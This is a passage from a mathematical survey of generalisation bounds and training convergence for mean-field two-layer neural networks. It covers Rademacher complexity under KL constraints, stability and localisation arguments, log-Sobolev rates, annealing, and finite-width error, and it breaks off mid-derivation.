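The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well its members can match random labels. Draw signs ε₁, …, εₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and average the best match over the signs and the inputs:

Rad = E sup (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ)

where the supremum runs over all f in the class. A single function has complexity zero. A class that can produce any outputs between −1 and 1 has complexity 1.

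We bound the gap by comparing the n training examples with n fresh ones. Swapping a training example with its fresh partner leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so we can multiply the difference between their losses by a random sign. The expected largest gap in the class is therefore at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. If the slope of the loss in f never exceeds 1 in absolute value, as with the logistic loss, a standard contraction inequality lets us replace the losses with the outputs, and this expected largest gap is at most 2·Rad. For the squared loss with |y| ≤ Y and |f| ≤ R, the slope can reach 2(R + Y), and the bound is multiplied by that factor.

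The key lemma is that if |h| ≤ R, the networks with KL(μ‖ν) ≤ M have

Rad ≤ R√(2M/n)

The proof rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function g(θ):

∫ g dμ ≤ KL(μ‖ν) + log ∫ eᵍ dν

To see why, let ν_g be the distribution with density proportional to eᵍν. Expanding KL(μ‖ν_g) shows that it equals the right side minus the left, and a KL divergence is never negative.

Now take g(θ) = (γ/n) Σᵢ εᵢ h(θ, xᵢ) for some γ > 0. Its average over μ is γ times the match between the network's outputs and the signs, so

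(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f_μ(xᵢ) ≤ (1/γ) · [M + log ∫ exp((γ/n) Σᵢ εᵢ h(θ, xᵢ)) ν(dθ)]

The right side no longer contains μ, so it also bounds the supremum. Next, average over the signs. The logarithm is concave, so moving the average inside it can only increase the result. For one neuron and one example, the average of exp(γεᵢh/n) over the sign is cosh(γh/n), which is at most exp(γ²R²/(2n²)). The signs are independent, so n such factors multiply to at most exp(γ²R²/(2n)). This leaves

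Rad ≤ M/γ + γR²/(2n)

and the best choice, γ = √(2Mn)/R, gives the lemma.

Neither the width nor the number of weights appears in the result. Without the KL limit, the best way to match random signs would be to put every neuron at the single θ that matches them best. That arrangement has infinite KL divergence, so the limit forces the network to average over many neurons that match the signs poorly.

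With M = 6.93, the expected gap is at most 2√(2 × 6.93/10,000) ≈ 0.075, and with M = 3.8 it is at most 0.055. The lemma bounds the largest gap in the ball, so a confidence level is easy to add. With |f| ≤ 1 the logistic loss varies by at most 1, so changing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity deviates from its average, then adds √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). For 99% confidence this term is 0.015, so the gap with M = 6.93 is at most 0.090.

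The bound covers the whole ball, so training does not have to find the exact minimiser. If the objective is within ε of its minimum, M rises by only ε/λ. A network with finitely many neurons lies outside every such ball because its KL divergence is infinite, so extending the bound to finite networks takes a separate argument.

### The original lemma and its first use

Chen and colleagues proved the lemma in 2020 by extending Meir and Zhang's 2003 argument from discrete to continuous distributions. Their version has the constant 2√(M/n) instead of √(2M/n) and requires M ≤ 1/2. The restriction makes sense because each neuron in their network is a·g(w, x) with |g| ≤ G and a Gaussian output weight a, and so is unbounded. The average over the signs and the prior is then at most (1 − γ²G²/n)^(−1/2), which is finite only when γ is small enough. The best γ meets this condition when M ≤ 1/2. For larger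 M, the same calculation gives a bound that grows like M/√n instead of √(M/n).

Suzuki and colleagues adapted the lemma to bounded neurons, which removes the limit on M. They kept the larger constant, which would raise the 0.075 in the example to 0.105.

Chen and colleagues used the lemma to bound the misclassification rate after noisy gradient descent with weight decay. They trained with the squared loss and the prefactor α/m, where a large α brings the network close to a kernel method. They assumed that an infinitely wide network with some distribution μ_true generates the labels without noise. Let D be the χ² divergence of μ_true from the prior, ∫(μ_true/ν − 1)² dν. If α ≥ √(nλ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the misclassification rate is at most

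(8G + 1)√(D/n) + 6√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

The proof compares the minimiser with a mixture that puts weight 1/α on μ_true and 1 − 1/α on the prior. The prior contributes nothing to the output, and the prefactor α cancels the 1/α, so the mixture has zero training loss. Its KL divergence from the prior is at most D/α². Since the mixture's regularised loss is at least as large as the minimiser's, the minimiser's KL divergence is also at most D/α², and its training loss is at most λD/α². When these bounds are substituted into the lemma, the α in front of the network cancels the α in the KL bound.

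With G = 1, D = 1, n = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the bound on test error is 0.09 + 0.098, or about 19% of new examples misclassified. If λ = 0.1, the condition on α requires α ≥ 32, and the KL divergence from the prior is then at most 0.001. The theorem therefore covers networks whose neuron distribution has hardly changed, so it is weak evidence that learning features improves test error. It also applies to the minimiser that an infinitely wide network approaches, and does not bound the error of a network after a given number of steps.

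### Localising around the population minimiser

The bound R√(2M/n) covers every distribution within M of the prior, but with many examples μ̂ should be confined to a much smaller region. Suzuki and colleagues measure distance from a different centre. Let μ* be the minimiser of the population objective, L̄(μ) + λKL(μ‖ν), which depends on the source of the data but not on the sample. Since μ̂ does at least as well as μ* on the training objective,

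[L̄(μ̂) + λKL(μ̂‖ν)] − [L̄(μ*) + λKL(μ*‖ν)] ≤ [L̄(μ̂) − L(μ̂)] − [L̄(μ*) − L(μ*)]

Let K = KL(μ̂‖μ*). The growth inequality from the convex formulation applies to the population objective too, so the left side is at least λK. The right side is a difference between two gaps, which should be small if μ̂ is close to μ*. The proof of the lemma works for a ball around any centre, so the right side is typically at most 2R√(2K/n). Putting the two together,

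λK ≤ 2R√(2K/n), and so K ≤ 8R²/(λ²n)

Substituting this back, the difference between the two population objectives is at most 8R²/(λn). In the example, K is at most 0.08 and the difference at most 0.008, where the first bound gave 0.075. For any comparison distribution μ° this also gives

L̄(μ̂) ≤ L̄(μ°) + λKL(μ°‖ν) + 8R²/(λn)

The training loss has dropped out, and the bound applies to the test loss directly.

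This sketch treats K as a fixed number, although it depends on the data. Suzuki and colleagues handle this by peeling, which means applying the bound to a series of balls whose radii double. This adds a term of order log log n. Their leading term is 32R²/(λn), or 0.032 in the example, to which the peeling and confidence terms must be added. With 10,000 examples, these constants remove most of the advantage. With a million examples, the leading term is 0.0003, compared with 0.0075 from the lemma alone.

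Earlier work had used localisation to get 1/n rates for two-layer networks, but its method needs the training loss to be of order 1/n. With the logistic loss, R must then grow like log n. Suzuki and colleagues point out that this would make their guarantee on training time useless, because the time would grow like n to a power proportional to d. Centring the ball on μ* avoids the problem because the training loss no longer has to be near zero.

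The same inequality gives two results for classification. Both assume that μ* classifies every input with a margin c, meaning y·f(x) ≥ c. The trained network's output differs from that of μ* by at most R√(2K) at any input, so if R√(2K) is less than c, the trained network classifies every new input correctly. In the example, R√(2K) is at most 0.4, which is small enough for a margin of 0.5 if we ignore the confidence terms. The number of examples needed is of order 1/λ², and the probability of failure falls exponentially in nλ².

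The other result needs only about 1/λ examples but does not guarantee perfect classification. It uses the part of the inequality that the growth bound drops, which is how far the loss at μ̂ lies above its tangent at μ*. This gap is at most 2R²/(λn) on average over inputs, and every misclassified input contributes at least 0.030 for the logistic loss and a margin of 0.5. With 5,000 examples, at most 0.004/0.030, or about 13%, of new inputs can therefore be misclassified, even though R√(2K) has risen to 0.57 and the guarantee of perfect classification no longer holds. When the useful λ shrinks like 1/d, as it does for sparse parity, this result needs about d examples, compared with about d² for perfect classification.

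### Replacing one training example

Aminian, Cohen and Szpruch (2023), in *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors*, take the stability route. Let μ̂′ be the minimiser after a fresh example z̃ replaces the first training example z₁. Then the expected gap equals

E[loss of μ̂ on z̃ − loss of μ̂′ on z̃]

The first term is the average test loss, because μ̂ does not depend on z̃. The second is the average training loss, because μ̂′ depends on z̃ exactly as μ̂ depends on z₁. This step does not require convexity and holds for any training method that treats the examples alike.

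The minimiser is a function of the data distribution, and a training set is a distribution with mass 1/n on each example. Replacing one example moves a mass of 1/n, so the change from μ̂′ to μ̂ is 1/n times the derivative of the minimiser with respect to the data distribution, averaged along the path between the two training sets.

The derivative comes from the Gibbs condition, λ log μ̂ = −(V_μ̂ + r|θ|²) + constant. Suppose the new example changes V by v(θ), and let q(θ) be the relative change in the density of neurons. Differentiating gives

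λq = −v − (change in V caused by q) + constant

When the neurons move, the outputs change, which changes V again. Because the loss is convex in μ, this second change always opposes q. So the root-mean-square of q over the neurons is at most 1/λ times that of v.

For bounded neurons the constants are easy to find. If the slope of the loss is at most 1 and |h| ≤ R, replacing one example changes V by at most 2R/n. The density then changes by a relative amount of at most 2R/(λn), and the output at any input by at most 2R²/(λn). The loss changes by no more than the output, so

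expected gap ≤ 2R²/(λn)

In the example this is 0.002, compared with 0.075 from the complexity route. This calculation works with the ordinary ridge penalty.

Aminian and colleagues prove an expected gap of order 1/(λn) for unbounded neurons as well. (Their symbol for λ is σ²/(2β²), and their bound appears as cβ²/n.) Their conditions are:

- The penalty on the weights must grow faster than |θ|⁸.
- The loss must be convex and non-negative, grow no faster than quadratically, and have a slope that grows at most linearly and a bounded second derivative.
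- The neuron must satisfy |h(θ, x)| ≤ C(1 + |x|)(1 + |θ|²). It need not be smooth, so a·max(0, w·x) qualifies, and so does a step function.
- The data must have a finite eighth moment. The version for the mean-square gap needs a finite sixteenth moment.

The eighth power arises because a neuron's output can grow like |θ|² and the first variation of the loss like |θ|⁴, and the proof has to average the square of the first variation. The condition rules out the ridge penalty, and with it the Gaussian prior and ordinary weight decay, so the theorem does not cover ReLU networks trained with weight decay. Penalties that meet the condition have very steep gradients, and ordinary gradient steps can diverge if the weights start out large.

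### Why a small gap does not mean a small test error

The rate 1/n looks much better than 1/√n, but it describes only one part of the test loss. An example that we can solve exactly shows the problem. Let every input be x = 1, let the neuron be h(θ, x) = θ, and let y equal 1 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. Fix the prior at N(0, 1), so that r = λ/2. With the squared loss, μ̂ is a Gaussian whose mean is the average label divided by 1 + r. The expected gap is exactly 0.5/(n(1 + r)). For n = 100 the average losses are:

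| λ | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2475 | 0.2525 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.2498 | 0.2545 | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 0.3589 | 0.3622 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.9437 | 0.9445 | 0.0008 |

No predictor can have a test loss below 0.25, the variance of the noise. The largest λ has the smallest gap and by far the worst test loss, because the penalty holds the output near zero. More data would shrink the gap in the last row but leave the test loss at about 0.94.

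The gap in this example also levels off at 0.005 as λ falls, while a bound of order 1/(λn) would keep growing. Training can only change one number, the network's output at x = 1, so the network cannot fit much noise however weak the penalty is. The general bounds also cover networks that can fit the noise at each input separately.

In general the test loss also contains the bias, λKL(μ°‖ν), which does not shrink as n grows unless λ shrinks too. Aminian and colleagues assume that some μ° with finite KL(μ°‖ν) fits the training data perfectly, and they obtain an expected test loss of order 1/√n when λ is of order 1/√n. The complexity argument gives the same order under this assumption, because M is then at most KL(μ°‖ν) for every λ.

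### On average or with high probability

An expected gap of order 1/n is an average over training sets, in which positive and negative gaps cancel. For a single training set the gap is usually much larger. In the exact example with λ = 0.1 and n = 100, the average gap is 0.0048, but the training loss varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.035, because some samples contain more noise than others. Because of this variation, a high-probability bound on the gap itself cannot be better than about 1/√n when the labels are noisy.

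Aminian and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound on the mean squared gap. The bound is of order 1/n for fixed λ, so the typical gap is at most of order 1/√n. Markov's inequality converts this into a weak probability bound, which at 99% confidence allows a gap ten times the root-mean-square value.

With bounded neurons, we can do this calculation for the logistic case. Replacing one training example changes the gap by at most 4/(λn) + 1/n, and we can use McDiarmid's inequality to get a confidence level from that.

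| Bound on the gap (λ = 0.1) | Holds | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | On average | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| Complexity | With probability 99% | 0.090 | 0.0090 |
| Stability | On average | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Stability | With probability 99% | 0.62 | 0.062 |

The stability bound is much smaller on average but about seven times larger at 99% confidence. Known sharper concentration inequalities for stable methods would lower the last row, but the complexity bound is a better starting point for a user who has one training set and wants a simple guarantee.

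Localisation does better than either because it compares μ̂ with μ* on the same sample rather than bounding the gap. The variation that affects both training losses then cancels, so Suzuki and colleagues can get a high-probability bound of order 1/(λn) even though the gap varies by 1/√n.

### Ridge penalties at any finite width

Penalties other than entropy can also control the test error of a wide network. Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks with a penalty on |a||w| summed over the neurons. For ReLU neurons this is equivalent to the ridge penalty, by the rescaling of a and w described earlier. With the mean-field scaling, their penalty strength is r.

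They assume that y = f*(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², that the inputs lie in the unit ball, and that f* is itself an infinitely wide ReLU network with a finite total weight S. (For a linear function β·x, S is 2|β|.) For large enough n, the expected squared difference between the trained network and f* is, up to a constant, at most

S²m^(−(d+3)/d) + (σ² + S²) · min(√(d log n / n), m·d log n / n)

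The bound holds for every width m. As m increases, the bound falls to a minimum where a narrow network balances the two terms, then rises. It falls again beyond a width of order √(n/(d log n)), where the second term stops growing. Experimenters have seen the same double descent in test error. If the unknown constant is 1, the second descent begins at a width of about five neurons for d = 6 and n = 1,000.

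Wide networks don't overfit in this analysis because their neurons line up in a limited number of directions. The n training inputs divide the space of hidden weights into at most 2nᵈ cones, and all neurons in a cone are active on the same training inputs. If two neurons in a cone have output weights of the same sign but point in different directions, replacing them with parallel neurons lowers the penalty without changing the training outputs. At the minimum, the number of distinct directions is therefore limited by n and d, whatever the width. The problem becomes a group lasso, a regression that penalises the size of whole groups of coefficients. Choosing among p groups adds about √(log p / n) to the bound, which is √(d log n / n) when p is of order nᵈ.

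Wang and Lin checked the alignment by training 100 neurons on 1,000 noisy samples of cos(2πx). With a ridge penalty of strength 0.01, the neurons had gathered around a few directions after 500 epochs and lined up exactly after 10,000. Without a penalty, they had also clustered by 500 epochs but had spread over two wide sectors by 10,000. An entropy penalty would rule out exact alignment, since neurons on a few lines have an infinite KL divergence from the prior. It limits complexity by keeping neurons spread out rather than by making them alike, as a ridge penalty does.

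They also prove that if S has no upper limit and the inputs are uniform on the sphere, no method can achieve a worst-case error below a constant times σ√(log n / n), so the rate for wide networks is close to the best possible. Random feature models, which fix the hidden weights and train only the output weights, do much worse in high dimensions. Their worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−2/d), which is about 0.4 for d = 20 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

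Like results for any penalty on the weights alone, these results describe global minimisers of a non-convex problem and give no method guaranteed to find one. The constants also depend on d, S and σ in ways the theorems leave implicit, so the theorems give no number to compare with 0.075. Wang and Lin's bounds hold with high probability, and for wide networks they also hold on average.

### Bounds based on the path norm

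The path norm, a close relative of the same penalty, averages |a| times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w over the neurons. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, show that the number of examples needed to learn with a bounded path norm does not depend on the width. Their error bound for the squared loss falls like n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), compared with √(log n / n) for earlier bounds of this kind.

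The improvement comes from a finer measure of the size of the function class, based on the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within ε. The logarithm of this number is at most of order ε^(−2d/(d+2)), which never grows faster than ε^(−2). For kernel methods learning the same functions, the corresponding quantity grows like ε^(−d). The constants are at most polynomial in d, while an earlier result with a similar rate left the dependence on d unclear.

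The exponent in the rate is 0.55 for d = 10 and 0.505 for d = 100, so in high dimensions the bound is hardly better than 1/√n. Liu and colleagues allow unbounded label noise, including Gaussian noise, and use concentration inequalities to bound the error with high probability. They face the same difficulty with training as Wang and Lin. They note that optimising over this space of functions is normally NP-hard, and their algorithm is efficient only for low-rank data.

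### Bounds that can be computed before training

Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, give bounds with constants that a user can compute before training starts, unlike the other bounds without an entropy penalty discussed so far. They analyse stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and a loss that has slope at most 1 but may be unbounded, such as the absolute error. They prove both average and high-probability versions.

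The headline rate is 1/√n in any dimension, but it applies only if the n examples used to measure the loss are independent of the training data. In that case, the bound describes how accurately a fresh test set estimates the test loss, not how much the network overfits. When the examples may be the training data, the rate is n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With 100 inputs, one output and 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.91, and halving it would take 2¹⁰¹ times as many examples.

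Even with the fast rate, the constants make the bound much larger than the measured error. In one simulation with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and only the hidden weights trainable, the measured error fell like n^(−0.51), as the theory predicts. At n = 5,000, the bound for these settings is about 0.40, while the line fitted to the measurements gives an error of about 0.004. When both layers train, the constant grows with the width and exponentially with the total amount of training. The bound is then about 13,000, while the measured error is still about 0.004.

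The table compares the theorems, taking λ as fixed where there is an entropy penalty.

| Work | Penalty | What the theorem bounds | Rate | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Entropy and ridge, large prefactor | Misclassification rate of the exact minimiser | 1/√n | With high probability |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Entropy and ridge | Misclassification rate near the minimiser | 1/(λn) | With high probability |
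| Aminian and colleagues | Entropy and a penalty steeper than \|θ\|⁸ | Gap of the exact minimiser | 1/(λn) | On average |
| Aminian and colleagues | The same | Mean-square gap | 1/n | On average |
| Wang and Lin | Ridge, or \|a\|\|w\| | Squared error of any global minimiser | √(d log n / n) for wide networks | Both |
| Liu and colleagues | Path norm | Squared error of a global minimiser | n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)) | With high probability |
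| Nguwi and Privault | Ridge | Gap after a given number of training steps | n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)) | Both |

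## Training a finite network for a finite time

The complexity lemma does not cover a network of m neurons, because the KL divergence of their empirical distribution from the prior is infinite. Training also stops before this distribution reaches the minimiser μ̂. To get a guarantee for the trained network, we have to bound how far its output on a new input can be from that of μ̂.

### An objective for m random neurons

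Training starts from random weights and adds fresh noise at every step. If we repeated it many times, the final weights would vary, following some joint distribution P over all m neurons. P has a density, although each single outcome is a set of points. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, therefore measure progress with an objective for P:

J_m(P) = E[training loss of the network] + (λ/m) · KL(P‖νᵐ)

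Here νᵐ is the distribution of m independent draws from the prior. For the infinitely wide network, the objective is J(μ) = L(μ) + λKL(μ‖ν). If the neurons are independent draws from μ, the KL divergence in J_m is m · KL(μ‖ν), so J_m(P) exceeds J(μ) only by the extra loss from having finitely many draws.

The excess J_m(P) − J(μ̂) controls the distance from P to m independent draws from μ̂:

(λ/m) · KL(P‖μ̂ᵐ) ≤ J_m(P) − J(μ̂)

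This follows from the tangent argument that gave the growth inequality for J. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality turns it into a statement about the output. Let e be the difference between the network's output and that of μ̂ at a new input, and suppose |h| ≤ R. For independent draws from μ̂, e is an average of m independent terms with mean zero, and Hoeffding's inequality gives E exp(m·e²/(4R²)) ≤ √2. Taking m·e²/(4R²) as the function in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives, for the trained network,

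E e² ≤ 4R² · [(J_m(P) − J(μ̂))/λ + 0.35/m]

The slope of the logistic loss is at most 1, so the network's expected test loss is higher than that of μ̂ by at most the square root of this bound. With R = 1, λ = 0.1 and m = 10,000, an excess of 0.0001 adds at most 0.064 to the test loss. The next step is to bound the excess.

### The log-Sobolev inequality

Suppose first that the network is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small. To bound how long J(μ) takes to approach its minimum, we need to show that it falls quickly whenever it is far above that minimum.

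Let π be the Gibbs distribution of μ, so that V_μ + r|θ|² equals −λ log π plus a constant. The earlier formula for the rate at which J falls then becomes

λ² ∫ |∇log(μ/π)|² dμ

The integral is the relative Fisher information of μ with respect to π. The distribution π satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant α if, for every μ,

KL(μ‖π) ≤ (1/2α) ∫ |∇log(μ/π)|² dμ

A Gaussian with standard deviation s has α = 1/s², so the prior has α = 2r/λ. A distribution π with two well-separated peaks has a very small α. If μ has the right shape within each peak but the wrong share of neurons in each, log(μ/π) is nearly constant within each peak. The Fisher information is then close to zero even though the KL divergence is not.

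The other ingredient is a pair of inequalities that Chizat calls the entropy sandwich:

λKL(μ‖μ̂) ≤ J(μ) − J(μ̂) ≤ λKL(μ‖π)

The left half is the growth inequality from the convex formulation. For the right half, convexity gives L(μ̂) ≥ L(μ) + ∫V_μ (μ̂ − μ)(dθ). Adding the penalties and replacing V_μ + r|θ|² by −λ log π gives

J(μ) − J(μ̂) ≤ λKL(μ‖π) − λKL(μ̂‖π)

and the last KL divergence is not negative.

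Putting the pieces together, J falls at a rate of at least 2αλ²KL(μ‖π), which is at least 2αλ times the excess. Therefore

J(μ_t) − J(μ̂) ≤ exp(−2αλt) · [J(μ₀) − J(μ̂)]

Chizat and, independently, Nitanda and colleagues proved this in 2022, assuming that the inequality holds with the same α for the Gibbs distribution of every μ. Earlier proofs of a rate needed strong regularisation. Chizat points out that the inequality only needs to hold for μ whose objective is no higher than at the start of training, because training never reaches the others.

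The guaranteed rate can be far below the actual one. In the earlier example, every input is x = 1, the neuron is h(θ, x) = θ, the prior is standard normal and λ = 0.1. Every Gibbs distribution is then a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so α = 1 and the theorem guarantees a rate of 2αλ = 0.2. If the neurons start from the prior, only their mean has to move, and the excess falls at the rate 4(1 + r) = 4.2. The theorem would give the same 0.2 even if the loss had no curvature.

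The upper bound in the sandwich can also be used to decide when to stop training. Nitanda and colleagues showed that λKL(μ‖π) equals the duality gap, the difference between J(μ) and a lower bound on J(μ̂) computed from the network's current errors. A user can therefore estimate an upper limit on the excess without knowing μ̂. They tested this on 1,000 examples with five inputs each, using a network of 1,000 tanh neurons with λ = r = 0.01. Their estimates of J(μ) and the lower bound came close together towards the end of about 10,000 steps. Both estimates are approximate, because they estimated the entropy in J(μ) from the distances between neighbouring neurons and approximated an integral over all possible weights in the lower bound.

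### How the rate depends on the temperature

For bounded neurons, α has an explicit lower bound. Suppose |V_μ(θ)| ≤ B for every μ and θ. The Gibbs distribution of μ is the prior multiplied by exp(−V_μ/λ) and rescaled. The largest value of this factor is at most exp(2B/λ) times the smallest. Holley and Stroock's perturbation lemma says that multiplying a density by such a factor divides α by at most the ratio of the largest value to the smallest, so

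α ≥ (2r/λ) · exp(−2B/λ)

Chizat states the bound in this form. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda use the weaker bound α ≥ (r/λ) · exp(−4B/λ), which comes from a cruder version of the lemma. For the logistic loss and |h| ≤ 1, we can take B = 1. The training times in the table come from the sharper bound, with the prior's standard deviation fixed at 1, so r/λ = 1/2.

| λ | exp(−4/λ) | exp(−2/λ) | Time for the excess to fall 100-fold |
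|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |

The number of steps is the time divided by the step size, so training at λ = 0.1 with a step size of 0.01 would take about 10¹² steps.

The exponential arises because a neuron in the wrong valley of V_μ + r|θ|² has to climb out by chance, and noise of temperature λ takes a time of order exp(b/λ) to carry it over a barrier of height b. Nitanda and colleagues note that the exponential may be unavoidable in general, because the assumptions allow any smooth, bounded landscape, including ones with deep valleys. A particular data set may have no such barriers, but the bound depends on the data only through B.

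If the neurons are unbounded but their outputs change at a limited rate with the weights, a different estimate applies. Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang (2024), in *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality*, show that if the gradient of V_μ is never longer than K, then

α ≥ (2r/λ) · exp(−K²/(2rλ) − 2√2·K/√(rλ))

This covers neurons of the form max(0, w·x) with a fixed output weight. If the loss has slope at most 1, K is at most the largest input norm. With the standard normal prior, the exponent is −(K²/λ² + 4K/λ), which is −140 for K = 1 and λ = 0.1, compared with −20 for bounded neurons.

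### Trainable output weights

A trainable output weight a makes V_μ unbounded, and for ReLU neurons the Gibbs distribution may not exist. One remedy is a stronger ridge penalty. For neurons that are smooth and grow like the square of their weights, Chizat shows that a uniform log-Sobolev inequality holds if the ridge coefficient r is greater than s·q, where s is an upper bound on the slope of the loss and q is the largest average of |h(θ, x)| over the data for any θ of length 1.

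A penalty that strong prevents learning when the noise is small. Because the loss is convex, a network with output f can lower it by at most s times the average of |f|, which is at most s·q·∫|θ|² μ(dθ). The ridge penalty adds r·∫|θ|² μ(dθ), which is larger. Without the entropy term, the best network therefore outputs zero everywhere.

If the hidden part is bounded, an ordinary ridge penalty is enough. Take h = a·g(w, x) with |g| ≤ 1 and the logistic loss. Then V_μ = a·G(w), where G is an average of g(w, xᵢ) over the examples weighted by the slopes of the loss, so |G| ≤ 1. Completing the square in the Gibbs exponent gives

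−[aG(w) + ra² + r|w|²]/λ = −(r/λ)·(a + G(w)/2r)² + G(w)²/(4rλ) − (r/λ)|w|²

In the shifted variable a + G(w)/2r, the output weight is Gaussian and independent of w. The distribution of w is the prior multiplied by a factor between 1 and exp(1/(4rλ)), so the Holley–Stroock lemma applies to it. If the gradient of G is at most K, undoing the shift stretches distances by at most 1 + K/(2r), which divides α by at most the square of that factor. The result is

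α ≥ (2r/λ) · exp(−1/(4rλ)) / (1 + K/(2r))²

This covers a·tanh(w·x) on bounded inputs. With the standard normal prior and K = 1, the bound is 0.15 at λ = 1 and 2 × 10⁻²⁴ at λ = 0.1. The bound gives only the log-Sobolev constant, and the theorems below on finite steps also require the gradient of V_μ to be bounded. Because the gradient of a·G(w) with respect to w grows with a, a complete guarantee still requires the output weight a to be fixed or bounded.

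### Lowering the temperature during training

Since α is large at high temperatures, one can start with strong noise and reduce it, a method known as annealing. Chizat analysed a temperature that falls like λ_t = c/log t with the ridge penalty fixed. If α is at least a constant times exp(−c*/λ) and c > c*, the distribution stays close to the minimiser as λ_t falls, and the regularised objective exceeds its current minimum by roughly t^(−(1 − c*/c)). For the logistic loss with |h| ≤ 1, c* = 2. The training loss plus ridge penalty, without the entropy term, converges to its minimum at the rate log log t / log t.

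That rate is very slow because the temperature falls so gradually. With c = 4, λ reaches 0.1 only at t = e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The ratio log log t / log t falls only from 0.19 at t = 10⁶ to 0.12 at t = 10¹². A faster schedule cannot have the same general guarantee, because when the loss is linear in μ, convergence can fail if the temperature drops faster than c/log t or if c is too small.

Chizat nevertheless got good results with a much faster schedule, in which the temperature fell like 20/(t + 1). The experiment used 50 particles on a two-dimensional torus to match a target made of 10 points. After 800 iterations, the annealed particles consistently had a lower loss than particles trained without noise, which got stuck in poor local minima.

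Suzuki and colleagues, in their paper on classification, halve λ in stages and hold the prior fixed. Their schedule makes use of the fact that V_μ shrinks as the network fits the data. For the logistic loss, the slope on an example is never larger than the loss on it, so |V_μ| ≤ R·L(μ). A rough version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose some μ° has KL(μ°‖ν) = M and a training loss of at most λM at every temperature in the schedule. The minimum of J at temperature λ is then at most 2λM.
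2. Each stage starts near the minimiser for temperature 2λ, where J is at most about 4λM. Halving the temperature can only lower J, and so can training, so L(μ) stays below 4λM for the whole stage.
3. Therefore |V_μ| ≤ 4λMR, and the bound on α becomes (2r/λ) · exp(−8MR).

The exponent now depends on M, the distance to a good solution, instead of the temperature. If λ = 0.01 and M = 5, for example, R must be about 3 for the logistic loss of μ° to be as low as λM = 0.05. The exponent is then −120 with halving and −600 without. Halving helps once λ is below 1/(4M), but if M grows in proportion to the input dimension, the training time is still exponential in the dimension.

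### Steps of finite size

With the gradient of the loss written out, the noisy gradient step from the convex formulation is

θⱼ ← (1 − 2ηr)·θⱼ − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) · ∇h(θⱼ, xᵢ) + √(2ηλ) · ξⱼ

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss in the output and ξⱼ is the noise. The neurons affect one another only through the outputs f(xᵢ). Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda proved that after k steps

excess ≤ exp(−αληk/2) · (initial excess) + C₁(λη + η²)/(λα) + C₂λ/(αm)

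The terms are the optimisation error, the step-size error and the width error. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the smoothness of the loss and the neurons, and C₁ also grows with the number of weights per neuron. This was the first bound for mean-field Langevin dynamics to include all three errors with none of them growing with training time.

The step-size error arises because the gradient stays fixed during a step while the neurons move. Keeping this error below ε requires a step size of order αε, so the number of steps is of order log(1/ε)/(λα²ε). One factor of α comes from the convergence rate and the other from the step size. For ε = 0.01 and the bounds on α in the table above, this gives about 25,000 steps at λ = 1 and 10²¹ at λ = 0.1, up to a constant factor.

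Each step evaluates all m neurons on all n examples, which takes n·m evaluations and about as many gradients. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 neurons, that is 10⁸ evaluations per step. If the objective depends on all pairs of particles, as in Chizat's torus experiment, each step requires m² evaluations instead. The squared loss can also be written in that form, but this saves time only if there are more examples than neurons and the average of h(θ, x)·h(θ′, x) over the data has a simple formula.

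Mini-batches reduce the computation per step but add another error term, 4K²/(λαb), where b is the number of examples per batch and K is an upper bound on the length of the gradients. To keep this term below 0.01 with K = 1, the batch must have about 3,000 examples at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1 it would need 2 × 10¹², far more than the whole training set, so the theorem doesn't justify using mini-batches there. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda prove that smaller batches are enough if the second derivatives are bounded. They also analyse variance reduction, which periodically recomputes the full gradient and uses it to correct the mini-batch gradients in between. This reduces the total computation by a factor of at least about √n.

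### How wide the network must be

Neurons that start as independent draws become dependent during training because their updates all depend on the same network errors. In a wide network this dependence is weak, so any small group of neurons still behaves almost like independent draws from the infinite-width distribution. Probabilists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence.

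Mei and colleagues' bound on the difference between the finite and the infinite network grows exponentially with training time. Chen, Ren and Wang removed this growth in 2022 by proving that the width error is at most Cλ/(αm), however long training lasts. The factor 1/α can still make the bound very large. At λ = 0.1, the bound on α above gives λ/α ≈ 5 × 10⁷, so guaranteeing a width error below 0.001 would require about C × 5 × 10¹⁰ neurons.

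Nitanda (2024), in *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks*, found a much shorter argument that eliminates α. After long training, P settles at a distribution P* that minimises J_m, so J_m(P*) is at most the value of J_m for m independent draws from μ̂. For independent draws the KL terms in J_m and J(μ̂) cancel, and the excess is just the average increase in training loss from sampling. The average output of the sample is the output of μ̂, so a loss whose second derivative is at most Q gives

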